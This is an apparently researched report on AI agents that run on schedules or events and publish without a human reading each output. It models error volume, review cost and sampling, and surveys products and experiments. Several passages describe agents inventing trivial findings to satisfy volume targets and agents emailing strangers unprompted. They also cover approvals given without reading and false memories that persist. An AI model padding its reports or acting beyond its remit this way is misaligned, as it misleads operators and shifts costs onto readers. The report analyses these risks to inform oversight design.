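# AI agents that publish without a human reading each output: effects on volume, quality and risk

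## How self-running agents differ from prompted chatbots

A self-running agent is an AI system that starts its own runs, on a schedule or in response to an event, and acts through software tools without a new human prompt each time. Such agents send email, post to chat channels and social networks, comment on code and publish web pages. A chatbot usually does nothing until a person types a request, and its answer stays on the screen unless that person copies or sends it elsewhere. The same language model can serve in either role. The main differences are what starts the model and whether a human reads its text before the text has an effect.

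In single-prompt use, a person asks for one output and then decides what to do with it. For example, an engineer gives a chatbot the night's server log at nine in the morning and asks for a summary. The chatbot lists eleven errors. She knows that four of them came from a planned restart, so she removes those and pastes the rest into her team's channel. In the self-running version, she writes the instruction once and gives an agent access to the logs and the channel. Every 30 minutes, the agent starts without a prompt, reads the new log entries and posts a summary. It posts the four false alarms at two in the morning along with the other errors, before she can remove them.

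In the first version, the engineer decided to ask, judged the answer, and decided to publish part of it. Automation can take these three decisions away from her one at a time.

Scheduling an agent moves the decision to ask for its output to the day of set-up. The engineer asks once for every summary the agent will write, 48 a day at half-hour intervals, before she knows what the logs will contain. If the summaries go to a private folder, she still judges and uses them as she did before scheduling them.

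A monitoring agent watches a system and reports only on changes, so the engineer no longer decides when to ask. The model also takes over part of the judgement, because it selects which changes are worth reporting and the engineer sees only those.

When an agent publishes automatically, no person decides whether to use its output, and judging that output has much less effect. The engineer can still read and correct the post, but like everyone else in the channel, she can't keep it from appearing there.

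### One run, step by step

A run is one period of agent activity, from trigger to stop. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, for example, the trigger is a timer set to 30 minutes by default. Each time the timer goes off, the program sends the model a stored prompt in place of a user's message, so no human writes a new prompt for that run. OpenClaw users have also put agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

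The stored text points the model to its standing instructions, which are a short checklist in a file. The operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent) can edit this file. Each item can have its own interval, so one timer can handle both an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours. The operator can also tell the agent to rewrite the checklist when it becomes outdated, which means the model then writes some of its own instructions.

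By default, each run continues the agent's main conversation and includes its history, which is around 100,000 tokens (word fragments) according to OpenClaw. Starting a fresh session for each run cuts that to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens and costs far less, but the model then has no record of what it reported half an hour earlier unless a file contains one.

Once the model has its instructions and context, it calls tools to read logs, search mail or edit files. Its access depends on what somebody granted at set-up, and the defaults can be broad. Claude Code scheduled tasks, a service that runs a coding agent in the cloud from saved prompts, gives the agent access to all of the user's connected services unless the user removes them. The agent can both read from and write to those services, and its messages and code changes appear under the user's name.

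For self-running agents, producing output and delivering it are separate steps. An OpenClaw heartbeat has no delivery target by default, so the model produces text but the program sends no message until the operator names a channel. On the agent-building platform CustomGPT, an answer stays in the conversation history unless the saved prompt tells the agent to email or post it, according to *How scheduled tasks works*. The platform also sends no alert when a run goes wrong partway through. Anthropic cautions that a run its service counts as succeeded is only one that ended without a reported failure, so the user has to open the transcript to learn whether the agent did the work.

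According to Anthropic, the saved prompt written at set-up gives the agent its assignment but cannot serve as consent to particular actions during a run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, gives a general reason, which is that permissions change. An agent may no longer have authority today for an action that its user authorised last week.

### Clocks, heartbeats and events

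The simplest trigger is a schedule. In a typical example from Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, an agent compiles a digest at eight each morning and checks an inbox every five minutes.

A heartbeat is a repeating trigger that wakes an agent to check whether anything needs doing. (Cloudflare uses the word instead for a signal that keeps an idle program from shutting down in the middle of a job.) A clock schedule works in much the same way but has a different purpose, which is to run a task such as a nine o'clock report whether or not anything has happened. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces OpenClaw's instructions to its agents, which recommend heartbeats when several checks can share one run, recent conversation matters and the timing can drift a little.

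An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule notices events late if they happen between wake-ups. *PM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents remember to act at the right moment, offers models a scheduled wake-up, or heartbeat, every 30 or 60 simulated minutes and warns them that it does not line up with the cues they have to catch. An agent with a heartbeat every half hour would not notice until 2:30 that a disk had filled up at 2:01.

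Event triggers let an agent start work without a person prompting it. When an email arrives or someone opens a pull request (a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject), the monitored system sends the agent a message describing the event. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building company agents, the agent combines this message with its author's instructions and chooses among actions the author has defined. Once the author publishes the agent, it reacts every time the trigger fires, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*.

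How much the agent does then depends on how busy the inbox or repository is, so the operator controls it only indirectly. Makers set limits partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives a limit of 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks, which is still far more prompts than most people would type. Anthropic drops repository events beyond an hourly cap.

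### Why some agents may stay silent

An agent that checks a healthy server every half hour would send 48 messages a day reporting that nothing had happened. To prevent this, OpenClaw's default prompt tells the model to answer with a code word, HEARTBEAT_OK, when nothing needs attention. The program strips out the code word and discards the reply if no more than 300 characters remain. Hermes Agent, a comparable program, has a similar silence marker. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* also describes a prompt that guards against invented work by telling the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed.

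However, the OpenClaw text that explains heartbeats also includes the instruction "don't just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time" and urges agents to use the time productively. How much such an agent produces on a quiet day depends on how the model reconciles these conflicting instructions, and an operator may not know in advance how much that will be.

It also matters whether code or the model enforces the silence. OpenClaw skips a run without calling the model if the checklist is empty, no item is due, or the hour falls outside a window the operator has set. The code word depends on how the model interprets the situation. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of the program code behind AI companions, distinguishes quiet settings that users control from inaction that the model chooses. In one of the systems it covers, the silence marker is only an instruction in a prompt, and the study did not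 test whether the instruction reliably stopped messages from going out.

An agent with this discretion can err in two ways, which *Always-On Agents* calls intrusion and missed help. Posting the planned restart as an alarm is an intrusion, and somebody in the channel will probably complain about it. If the agent wrongly treats a filling disk as needing no attention, it posts nothing, so reviewing outputs cannot catch the mistake. Somebody would have to read the records of runs that produced no output.

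### From reading every output to reading none

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much of the work people still do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels. At the highest, the user is an "observer" who can only read activity logs and press an emergency stop. For published text, it is more useful to rank agents by what share of their outputs a human reads, and when.

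Under per-output review, a human reads each output and can stop it before it takes effect. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for running AI agents on code repositories, supports this with an optional step that pauses the job until a designated reviewer approves it. GitHub enforces the pause in its own infrastructure, outside any logic the agent could influence.

Review by sampling, in which a human reads only a chosen or random share of the outputs, requires little more than a stored record. For example, Warp's *Ambient Agents Overview* describes a transcript of each run that a team can inspect afterwards. A sample can show how often an agent errs, but reviewers won't catch the errors outside it. If they read the sample after publication, the errors they find will already have been published.

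In review by exception, a human reads only what the system or a recipient flags. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a user in this role as an "approver", whom the agent consults after a failure, in a high-risk state, or under conditions the user set in advance. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lists three occasions for involving a human (notify, question and review). On "notify" occasions, the agent flags an important event but takes no action on it.

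Oversight of these agents depends on how well automated checks flag problems. In Claude Code scheduled tasks, a second model acts as a classifier, allowing or blocking most actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The user hears about an action only in particular cases, such as after repeated blocks. GitHub's automated check scans proposed outputs for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs that hidden instructions have misled the agent. These security checks are worthwhile, but an error summary with the wrong count could pass all of them.

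Even when a person must approve each output, they may do so without reading it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent disengaged users and "meaningless approvals" as an open question for its approver level. Only surveys and usage records can show how often operators read what their agents produce. With the least oversight, nobody reads anything before it takes effect. Google's personal agent Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before certain actions, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that users who are offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

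### No prompt is not the same as no review

"Autonomous" tends to mean both that no one prompts the agent for each output and that no one reviews each output, but either can be true without the other.

An agent can start by itself, and a person can still read everything it writes before it is published. Such an agent differs from a prompted chatbot only in that nobody has to decide to ask it. In one use suggested by Anthropic, a monitoring tool starts the agent when errors cross a threshold, the agent drafts a fix as a pull request, and the engineer on call reviews it. GitHub likewise presents scheduled agents as producing material for people to approve or merge.

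The reverse case, in which a human prompts the output but nobody reviews it before publication, is older and very common. When a customer types a question into a company's support chatbot, nobody at the company reads the answer before the customer does. A marketer might also request 200 product descriptions in a single prompt and upload them unread.

The rest of this report is mainly about agents that act without a human prompting them or reviewing their output. These agents are harder to identify than their makers' descriptions suggest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with OpenClaw agents, found that most actions that looked autonomous still involved some human help, such as noticing a failure, restarting a job or triggering a heartbeat by hand. This was partly because software faults stopped scheduling from working for some agents in the first few days. But even after the repairs,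 the experimenters saw the self-directed behaviour that others had described only when an operator had explicitly instructed it.

### Products available in late 2026

By late 2026 the makers of the best-known chatbots all offered some form of self-running agent, as did several suppliers of developer and office software. Many of these were provisional. Anthropic labelled its scheduled tasks a research preview, GitHub (2026) moved Agentic Workflows into public preview on 11 June, and Google called Gemini Spark experimental. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists work and school accounts as ineligible, along with users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Copilot Studio's autonomous agents, the earliest of the dated releases, have been generally available since March 2025, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*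 (2025).

| Product | What can start a run | Frequency or number | Human check that the maker describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Clock; checks for changes; Gmail, Slack or GitHub events | Schedules hourly at most; 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on plan | The task pauses if an action needs approval, as sending a message may |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Clock; a matching email; news on a chosen topic | Schedules hourly at most; 50 active schedules | Confirmation before certain actions, including sending messages |
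| Claude Code scheduled tasks (Anthropic) | Clock; a request from another program; GitHub events | Schedules hourly at most | A classifier rules on most actions; some still wait for the user |
| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Clock; events in Microsoft and partner services | Service quotas | Testing before publication; an activity record afterwards |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitHub) | Clock; repository events; requests from other programs | A default spending cap on each run | People control merges; an approval gate is optional |
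| OpenClaw (OpenClaw) | Heartbeat; clock; system events | Heartbeat every 30 minutes by default | The operator must choose a channel before heartbeat messages go out |

In at least one of these products, users can receive scheduled output they never requested. When someone connects a financial account to ChatGPT, OpenAI may create a weekly finance update for them, and the updates continue until the user pauses or deletes the task.

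## What theory predicts when nobody reads each output

A formula shows how higher volume and the loss of review combine. Let N be the number of outputs in a month, p the share of them that are bad, and c the share of the bad ones that a reviewer catches. The number of bad outputs released is then N × p × (1 − c). A bad output is one the operator would have stopped after reading it, for example because it has a wrong count or a leaked name.

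The following example uses invented numbers. A person asks a chatbot for 150 outputs a month and reads each one. If 2% are bad, she receives three bad items a month. If she catches 80% of those, she releases 0.6 a month, or about one every seven weeks. An agent that produces one item every 30 minutes makes 1,440 in 30 days. With the same fault rate and no reviewer, it releases 28.8 bad items a month, or about one a day.

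That is a 48-fold rise in bad items released. Higher volume accounts for a factor of 9.6, and the loss of review for a factor of 5, since the person let through one bad item in five and the agent lets through all of them. Slowing the unreviewed agent to 150 items a month would reduce the bad items released to 3 a month, while restoring review at the higher volume would reduce them to 5.8. Getting back to 0.6 through better quality alone would require the agent's fault rate to fall to about one item in 2,400.

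### The reviewer's time

Restoring the review is harder than the formula suggests, because c depends on N. At ten minutes per item, reading a month's output of 1,440 items takes 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The person with 150 items needed 25 hours.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a review team as a queue. Drafts arrive at random, reviewers have limited hours, and missed errors return later as repair work. Time spent on one draft catches errors in it but delays every draft waiting behind it. A reviewer who weighs these two effects skips any draft whose estimated risk of error is below θ/(κK), where θ is the harm from the delay that review time causes, κ is the reviewer's skill and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, so even a careful reviewer skips more drafts. In one illustrative calculation, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%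 as risky drafts became more common.

If work arrives faster than the team can handle it, the queue grows without limit. A reviewer who has 160 hours a month but receives 240 hours of reading falls another 80 hours behind each month. She has to slow the agent, read less, or publish later and later.

Waits can also grow when the average time per task falls. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but 15% of tasks come back for long repairs. Those repairs make the average wait longer than under manual work, unless the manual team was already using more than about three-quarters of its capacity.

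### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when p × c × loss exceeds its cost, where p × c is the chance that the review stops a bad item. In the example, that chance is 1.6%, so a $5 review pays for itself if a bad item would cost more than $312.50. Over a month, the operator would spend $7,200 on reviews to stop 23 bad items.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that extracts figures from documents. Review lowers the expected loss only if q < 1 − r − cost/loss, where q is the chance that an item is correct and r is the chance that it is wrong after review. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of item, because losses and review costs differ. An agent that writes both office weather notes and refund decisions would therefore need at least two review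 policies.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a mixture of this kind, in which a human approves each decision that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people, and other decisions get lighter oversight. It also describes how each arrangement fails. People who approve each decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many, people who monitor for exceptions lose vigilance, and people who review only totals notice harm to individuals late.

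An automated check costs far less than a human one. If a second model caught 80% of the bad items, the agent would release 5.8 bad items a month without anyone spending 240 hours checking. But the two models may miss the same errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. A check that scores well on planted errors could still catch few of the errors the writing model tends to make.

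The 80% for the human reviewer is also an assumption, and the experiments in the next section give measured values.

### What a sample can reveal

An operator who can't read everything may read a random sample. If 2% of items are bad, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing no bad items and making the agent look faultless. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, the operator has to read 149 items, which takes almost 25 hours. A reader who recognises only 80% of bad items has to read 186 for the same chance. If a fault affects one item in 1,000, even a perfect reader has to read 2,995 items, which is more than two months of output.

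By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n random items contain no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Fifty clean items are therefore compatible with a 6% fault rate, or 86 bad items a month.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much more a reader should trust a document after a check of some of its claims finds no errors. They assembled documents of 10 to 80 claims from fact-checking datasets, put two false claims in each unreliable document, and checked five claims at random. The unreliable documents passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% of the time when they had 80. If a reader initially thought a document was as likely to be reliable as not, a passed check would raise their confidence that it was reliable to 82% for a 10-claim document, but only to 53% for an 80-claim one.

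The result depends on the number of errors staying fixed as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak made one claim in five false at every length, confidence after a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. A steady 2% fault rate resembles this second case, so a sample of 50 items is about as informative for an agent that writes 1,440 a month as for one that writes 14,400. The dilution matters for rare, serious errors. If the agent that writes 1,440 posts a month leaks one password in that time, a sample of 50 has a 3.5% chance of including that post. Like Bańka and Chudziak's calculations, these figures assume that the checker never makes a mistake.

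Reading a sample before release stops few bad items. An operator who reads 50 items and catches 80% of the bad ones among them removes only 0.8 of the 28.8 bad items. The sample is useful mainly for deciding whether to correct the agent or switch it off.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each item is either good or bad, independently of the others. Autonomous agents depart from these assumptions in at least four ways.

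**Output nobody wanted.** A prompt is evidence that at least one person wants the answer, but an agent that runs on a timer publishes without that evidence. An accurate summary of an uneventful half hour counts as good in the formula, even though somebody still has to open it. Suppose that 1,400 of the 1,440 summaries are accurate but contain nothing useful, and that each of these takes 15 seconds to dismiss. A reviewer who checked only for accuracy would approve all 1,400, but a reader would spend nearly six hours a month dismissing them and might stop reading before an important one arrives.

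**A faulty instruction can cause the same error repeatedly.** The engineer in the previous section could tell a chatbot about planned restarts in her next prompt, but her agent posts the same false alarms after every restart until somebody edits its instructions.

Repeating a mistake across many items can change the risk without changing the average number of bad items. Suppose that each month's instruction has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that ruins every item, and that the agent makes no other errors. The average is still 28.8 bad items a month, but 49 months in 50 have none and the remaining month has 1,440. If errors were independent, with the same average, most months would have between 18 and 39. An operator who tested such an agent for a month would probably see nothing wrong. But a mistake that affects every item is easy to find. Somebody who read one post a day would see it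 within 48 posts, so reading the first outputs after each change of instructions is worthwhile even for an operator who reads nothing later.

Many agents save notes for later runs, and a false note can cause errors long after it was saved. If an agent saves a false note on day 10 and it ruins a tenth of all later items, the agent will have produced 96 extra bad items by the end of the month.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured whether altered facts persist in the memory of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and how they affect its answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered facts remained in memory. The altered facts raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the altered record. When the model received no feedback on its answers, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases.

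Deleting a false note may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent stores a faulty rule, acts on it, and keeps a record of the actions. When the agent later draws lessons from its records, it can derive the same rule again. The evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

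The same study also compared memory designs on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. With Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents that stored rules alongside records of past actions did worse on all three than agents that stored only the records. Llama-4-Scout's success on the science tasks fell from 20% to 7%. But with Gemma-4-31B-it, storing rules improved results on two of the three, so the harm depends on the model.

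*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that some wrong records enter an agent's memory even when people inspect its work. Correcting the memory also doesn't retract messages the agent has already sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classes the effects of such messages separately, as external impact.

When errors accumulate, the timing of reviews matters as well as their number. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a method for spacing a fixed number of reviews over a long task. An early review is better when long drafts are a burden to read, and a later one is better when the user worries more about accumulated error.

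An operator who can't read the outputs may judge the agent by how many there are. If the instruction asks for at least one finding per run, the agent can satisfy it with a trivial or invented finding on a night when nothing happened. OpenClaw advises its agents not to stay silent every time, which encourages the same behavior. N and p then both rise while the operator's figures improve.

Catalini and colleagues expect agents to optimise a measure at the expense of its purpose wherever humans can't feasibly check one against the other. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The emails that agents sent to strangers in the AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents, may be an example, which a later section examines. An automated check that uses the same measure would approve such output, even though a human reader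 might notice at once that it was pointless.

### When publishing unread makes sense

Under the break-even rule, review also loses money when bad items are rare or do little damage. If a false alarm in a team channel costs $10 of people's time, a $5 review prevents an average loss of 16 cents. Reading all 1,440 items would cost $7,200 and prevent about $230 of losses. If one item in 1,000 is bad, the same review pays for itself only if a bad item costs more than $6,250.

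Speed can matter more than accuracy. A warning at 2:01 a.m. that a disk is filling up loses most of its value if it waits until 9 a.m. for an engineer's approval. The formula doesn't account for this loss of value from delay, which affects good items as well as bad ones.

An agent can also do work that nobody would do by hand, such as reading a server log every half hour, day and night, for a month. Bartolucci and Vivo's test for whether AI relieves an overloaded team compares the time for review and repairs with the time for manual work, but here the agent replaces no manual work. Without it, the server would go unwatched, so an unreviewed agent that catches a few real faults may be worth having even if it also publishes 28.8 bad posts.

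In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a field of study and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof assistant, software that verifies each logical step, had confirmed several results.

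This supports removing human review during production, where other agents and software can check the work. It gives less support to publishing unread output, because the authors don't claim that all of it is correct or new. How far the clean result extends to the unchecked output also depends on how they chose what to check. They released the collection unedited and described its status openly, so readers at least know that nobody has reviewed all of it.

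Reviewing fewer outputs can improve the review of the rest. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that people judge approval requests less well when the requests come too often or under time pressure. An operator who skips reading routine log summaries may have more attention for a message to a customer.

### Who reads instead

The case for publishing unread depends on whose losses the operator counts. When the operator stops spending 240 hours a month on review, other people take over some of the reading. Suppose all 1,440 items go to one channel with 20 members, and each member spends half a minute on each item. Together the members also spend 240 hours a month, and they see the bad items that review could have stopped. Each member loses only 12 hours, and each half-minute loss is too small to be worth complaining about.

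*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the same transfer in scientific publishing. An author has to set out an argument clearly only once. If the author doesn't, every reader who wants to verify the argument has to reconstruct it, so the total work grows with the readership.

Checking an article can cost far more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had language models write deliberately false articles and used an AI agent to fact-check them. Articles by the cheap models Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast cost about 0.1 cents each to write and more than 20 cents each to check. The checking figure is an estimate based on the prices of web searches and of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Articles designed to deceive may be harder to check than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

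This transfer changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a bad item costs the operator $100 in corrections and recipients $400 in wasted work. In the running example, a $5 review is worthwhile when the full $500 is counted, but an operator who counts only the $100 will skip it. Catalini and colleagues regard this as a market failure in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents and spread the risks over everyone else.

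Economists studied a similar problem with junk mail and spam. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, proposed making messages more expensive to send. Senders would then screen their own messages, which takes them little effort because they know the contents. Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, proposed an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that a stranger must risk to deliver a first message.

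*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adapts the idea to AI. Submissions beyond an ordinary limit would carry a cost tied to the sender's identity, and nobody would have to judge the content to apply that cost. The paper suggests journals and private platforms as the first adopters.

Van Zandt's argument doesn't directly apply to self-running agents, because an operator who reads nothing doesn't know what their agent is sending. A charge for each delivery would still give that operator a reason to start reading or to send less. Even at one cent per delivery, the operator in the 20-person example would pay $288 a month.

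### Economic models of cheap content

Published models of cheap content and limited attention make different assumptions about volume, and these assumptions largely determine their predictions. In the oldest model compared here, from Anderson and de Palma's *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (2012), advertisers compete for the same attention, and total volume levels off but remains too high. In a related model of senders "shouting" to be heard, Anderson and de Palma find that raising the cost of sending a message can leave every sender better off, because each message faces less competition.

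*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) holds volume fixed at one item per provider per period. Providers decide how much effort to put into each item, and consumers decide whether to search for good items or view at random. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), AI volume instead imposes a search cost on every consumer. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) studies rules that make creators label AI content, and also assumes one item per creator.

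| Model | What determines volume | What limits the audience | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and de Palma | Advertisers' profits | Competition among ads for attention | Volume levels off but is excessive |
| Chujyo and colleagues | Fixed, at one item per provider | Consumers view a set fraction of items | Quality collapses if careful choice costs more than it gains |
| Zhang and Zhang | The number of producers who adopt AI | Search costs that rise with AI volume | Welfare rises if congestion matters little; otherwise it rises and then falls |
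| Wu and colleagues | Fixed, at one item per creator | Viewers discount content labelled as AI | Mandatory labels help only at intermediate AI value and cost savings |
| Catalini and colleagues | Computing power and knowledge | Human time for verification | Firms profit from unverified agents while hidden losses grow |

Chujyo and colleagues show that quality can collapse without a large increase in content. The collapse is certain when mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) is less than c_A, where m is the number of items, σ is the fraction a consumer can view, b_H − b_L is the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and c_A is the search cost. In their model, consumers view the same fraction of items at the same search cost regardless of how many items there are. But if an agent multiplies the number of posts by ten, someone with half an hour to read will view a smaller fraction of them and face a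 higher search cost.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, search cost rises with volume through the term β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI content, β is consumers' sensitivity to clutter and η is a scaling factor. The logarithm means that each additional item does less harm than the one before. The model measures D by the number of producers who use AI, so D doesn't change when one operator raises output from 150 items to 1,440. The prediction that welfare eventually falls depends on a high β, which Zhang and Zhang chose for illustration and did not measure.

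*Strategic Content Creation with Age of GenAI* (2025) assumes, more optimistically, that users divide their attention in proportion to quality, so poor content can't crowd out good content merely by being plentiful. This assumption suits a platform with excellent ranking better than an inbox that shows messages in order of arrival.

Catalini and colleagues come closest to modelling an operator who publishes without reading, because firms in their model can deploy agents whose work nobody verifies. But they assume that only verified agent work adds to useful production and that the rest wastes resources and creates risk. Under that assumption, a correct disk warning that an engineer acts on has no value if nobody had the resources to verify it.

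## Controlled experiments on human checks and on agents left running

An experimenter could measure the effect of per-output review by running one model twice on the same inputs, once with a person who reads each output and can change or stop it, and once with everything going out unread. Any consistent gap in quality would come from the reviewer. Many experiments on human–AI decision making come close to this design because they record how well the AI does alone. Experiments that leave agents running usually include only the unread run, so they show what the agents produce but not how much of it a reviewer would have stopped.

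### Human checks compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which resembles having a person review each output.

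On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses a gap in standard deviations, a measure of the spread between individual scores. On the measures the researchers chose, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would usually have been better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the same AI alone. This figure comes nearest to isolating the effect of the human check. Where people did better, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46, and also beat the AI alone. A check therefore tended to improve AI output when the checker was better at the task than the AI, and to damage it otherwise. Because this pattern comes from comparing different experiments,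 other differences between the tasks could explain part of it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone when participants chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but slightly better when they created open-ended content (0.19). With only 34 results for open-ended tasks, the true effect there could have been zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

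A reviewer who approves or rejects a finished post is choosing from fixed options, even if writing the post was open-ended, so the better results on creation tasks don't show that review helps agents that write. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that those tasks went better because people supplied the ideas and the AI filled in the routine parts. Someone who sees only the final draft can contribute much less.

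These results are now mainly of historical interest. The literature search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have used a modern language model. If the same pattern held, human checks would lower average accuracy in more cases as models overtake people at more tasks. That is an extrapolation, and the effects varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one job. Operators also care about rare, serious errors, so a reviewer who makes the typical post slightly worse may still be worth having if she catches the one that contains a password.

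Medical studies appear to give a more favourable answer. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 of 140 reports favoured human–AI teams over human-only practice, including 9 of the 11 results on administrative and documentation work. According to the review, this count should not be treated as a measure of effectiveness, because the outcomes ranged from task performance to user acceptance. The count is consistent with the meta-analysis, which also found gains over people working alone. That comparison shows what happens when a hospital adds AI to a human process, so it can't be used to judge the effect of removing the human from an AI process.

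A human check helps most when the person and the AI make different mistakes. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a framework paper, such teams gain most on complex, uncertain tasks where human and AI errors can offset each other. On well-defined, highly structured tasks, AI alone often does best. The log summary from the earlier example involves both kinds of work. An engineer who recounts the errors will probably add little, but she knows about the planned restart, and the model has no information about it.

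### Accepting too much and overruling too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Vaccaro and colleagues call this overreliance and contrast it with underreliance, in which people ignore good advice because they distrust automation. A reviewer who accepts everything wastes her time and catches no errors, but the output is still as good as the AI's own. Review makes the published output worse only if the reviewer spoils more correct answers than she fixes wrong ones.

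An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows both outcomes. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's advice 90%.

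The AI alone got 27 of every 100 bird images wrong, while people working with the AI got 10 wrong, a net reduction of 63%. For hotel reviews, adding people raised the errors from 27 to 31 per 100. These results can be compared with the 80% catch rate assumed in the previous section, except that they also count the mistakes people introduced. Automation bias can't explain the loss on hotel reviews, because participants who accepted every AI answer would have made only 27 errors per 100. Participants must have overruled correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

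Wrongly overruling the AI matters more when the AI makes fewer errors. The self-running agent in the earlier example writes 1,440 items a month, of which 28.8 are bad. A reviewer who corrects 80% of those removes 23 errors. If she also spoils 2% of the 1,411 good items, she adds 28, leaving more errors than if she had not reviewed them. To reduce the total, she has to spoil fewer than about 1.6% of the good items. With an AI that is wrong 27% of the time, the same reviewer could spoil almost 30% of the good items before the check became harmful. A reviewer who can only release or withhold a post won't introduce false statements, but she can withhold a correct warning.

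Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and displaying its confidence, had no significant effect on how well the combination performed across the pooled experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues see more promise in dividing the work in advance, so that each party does the part it is better at. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. For the log agent, this would mean that software does the counting and the engineer decides only which errors matter.

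There is less evidence on how accuracy changes as the reviewer's workload grows. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists workload, fatigue and time of day among the factors that can materially change people's performance and how far they rely on AI. This supports the expectation that reviewers catch less as the queue grows, but the paper doesn't give a rate. Neither does the meta-analysis, which didn't test workload. Some of its experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, others on as many as 500. Even 500 is about a third of what the example agent writes in a month, so these tests can't show how carefully someone reads after several weeks of routine summaries.

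### Language models as judges

An operator who can't afford human readers may use a second model to accept or reject what the first one writes. In *AgentEval*, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models used this way rate text as people do. They generated 30 six-sentence news stories, half with GPT-4 and half with a model they call Ollama 3.1. Ten software developers and researchers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, interestingness, fairness and clarity. Model-based agents, each given the age, job and personality traits of one participant, then rated the same stories.

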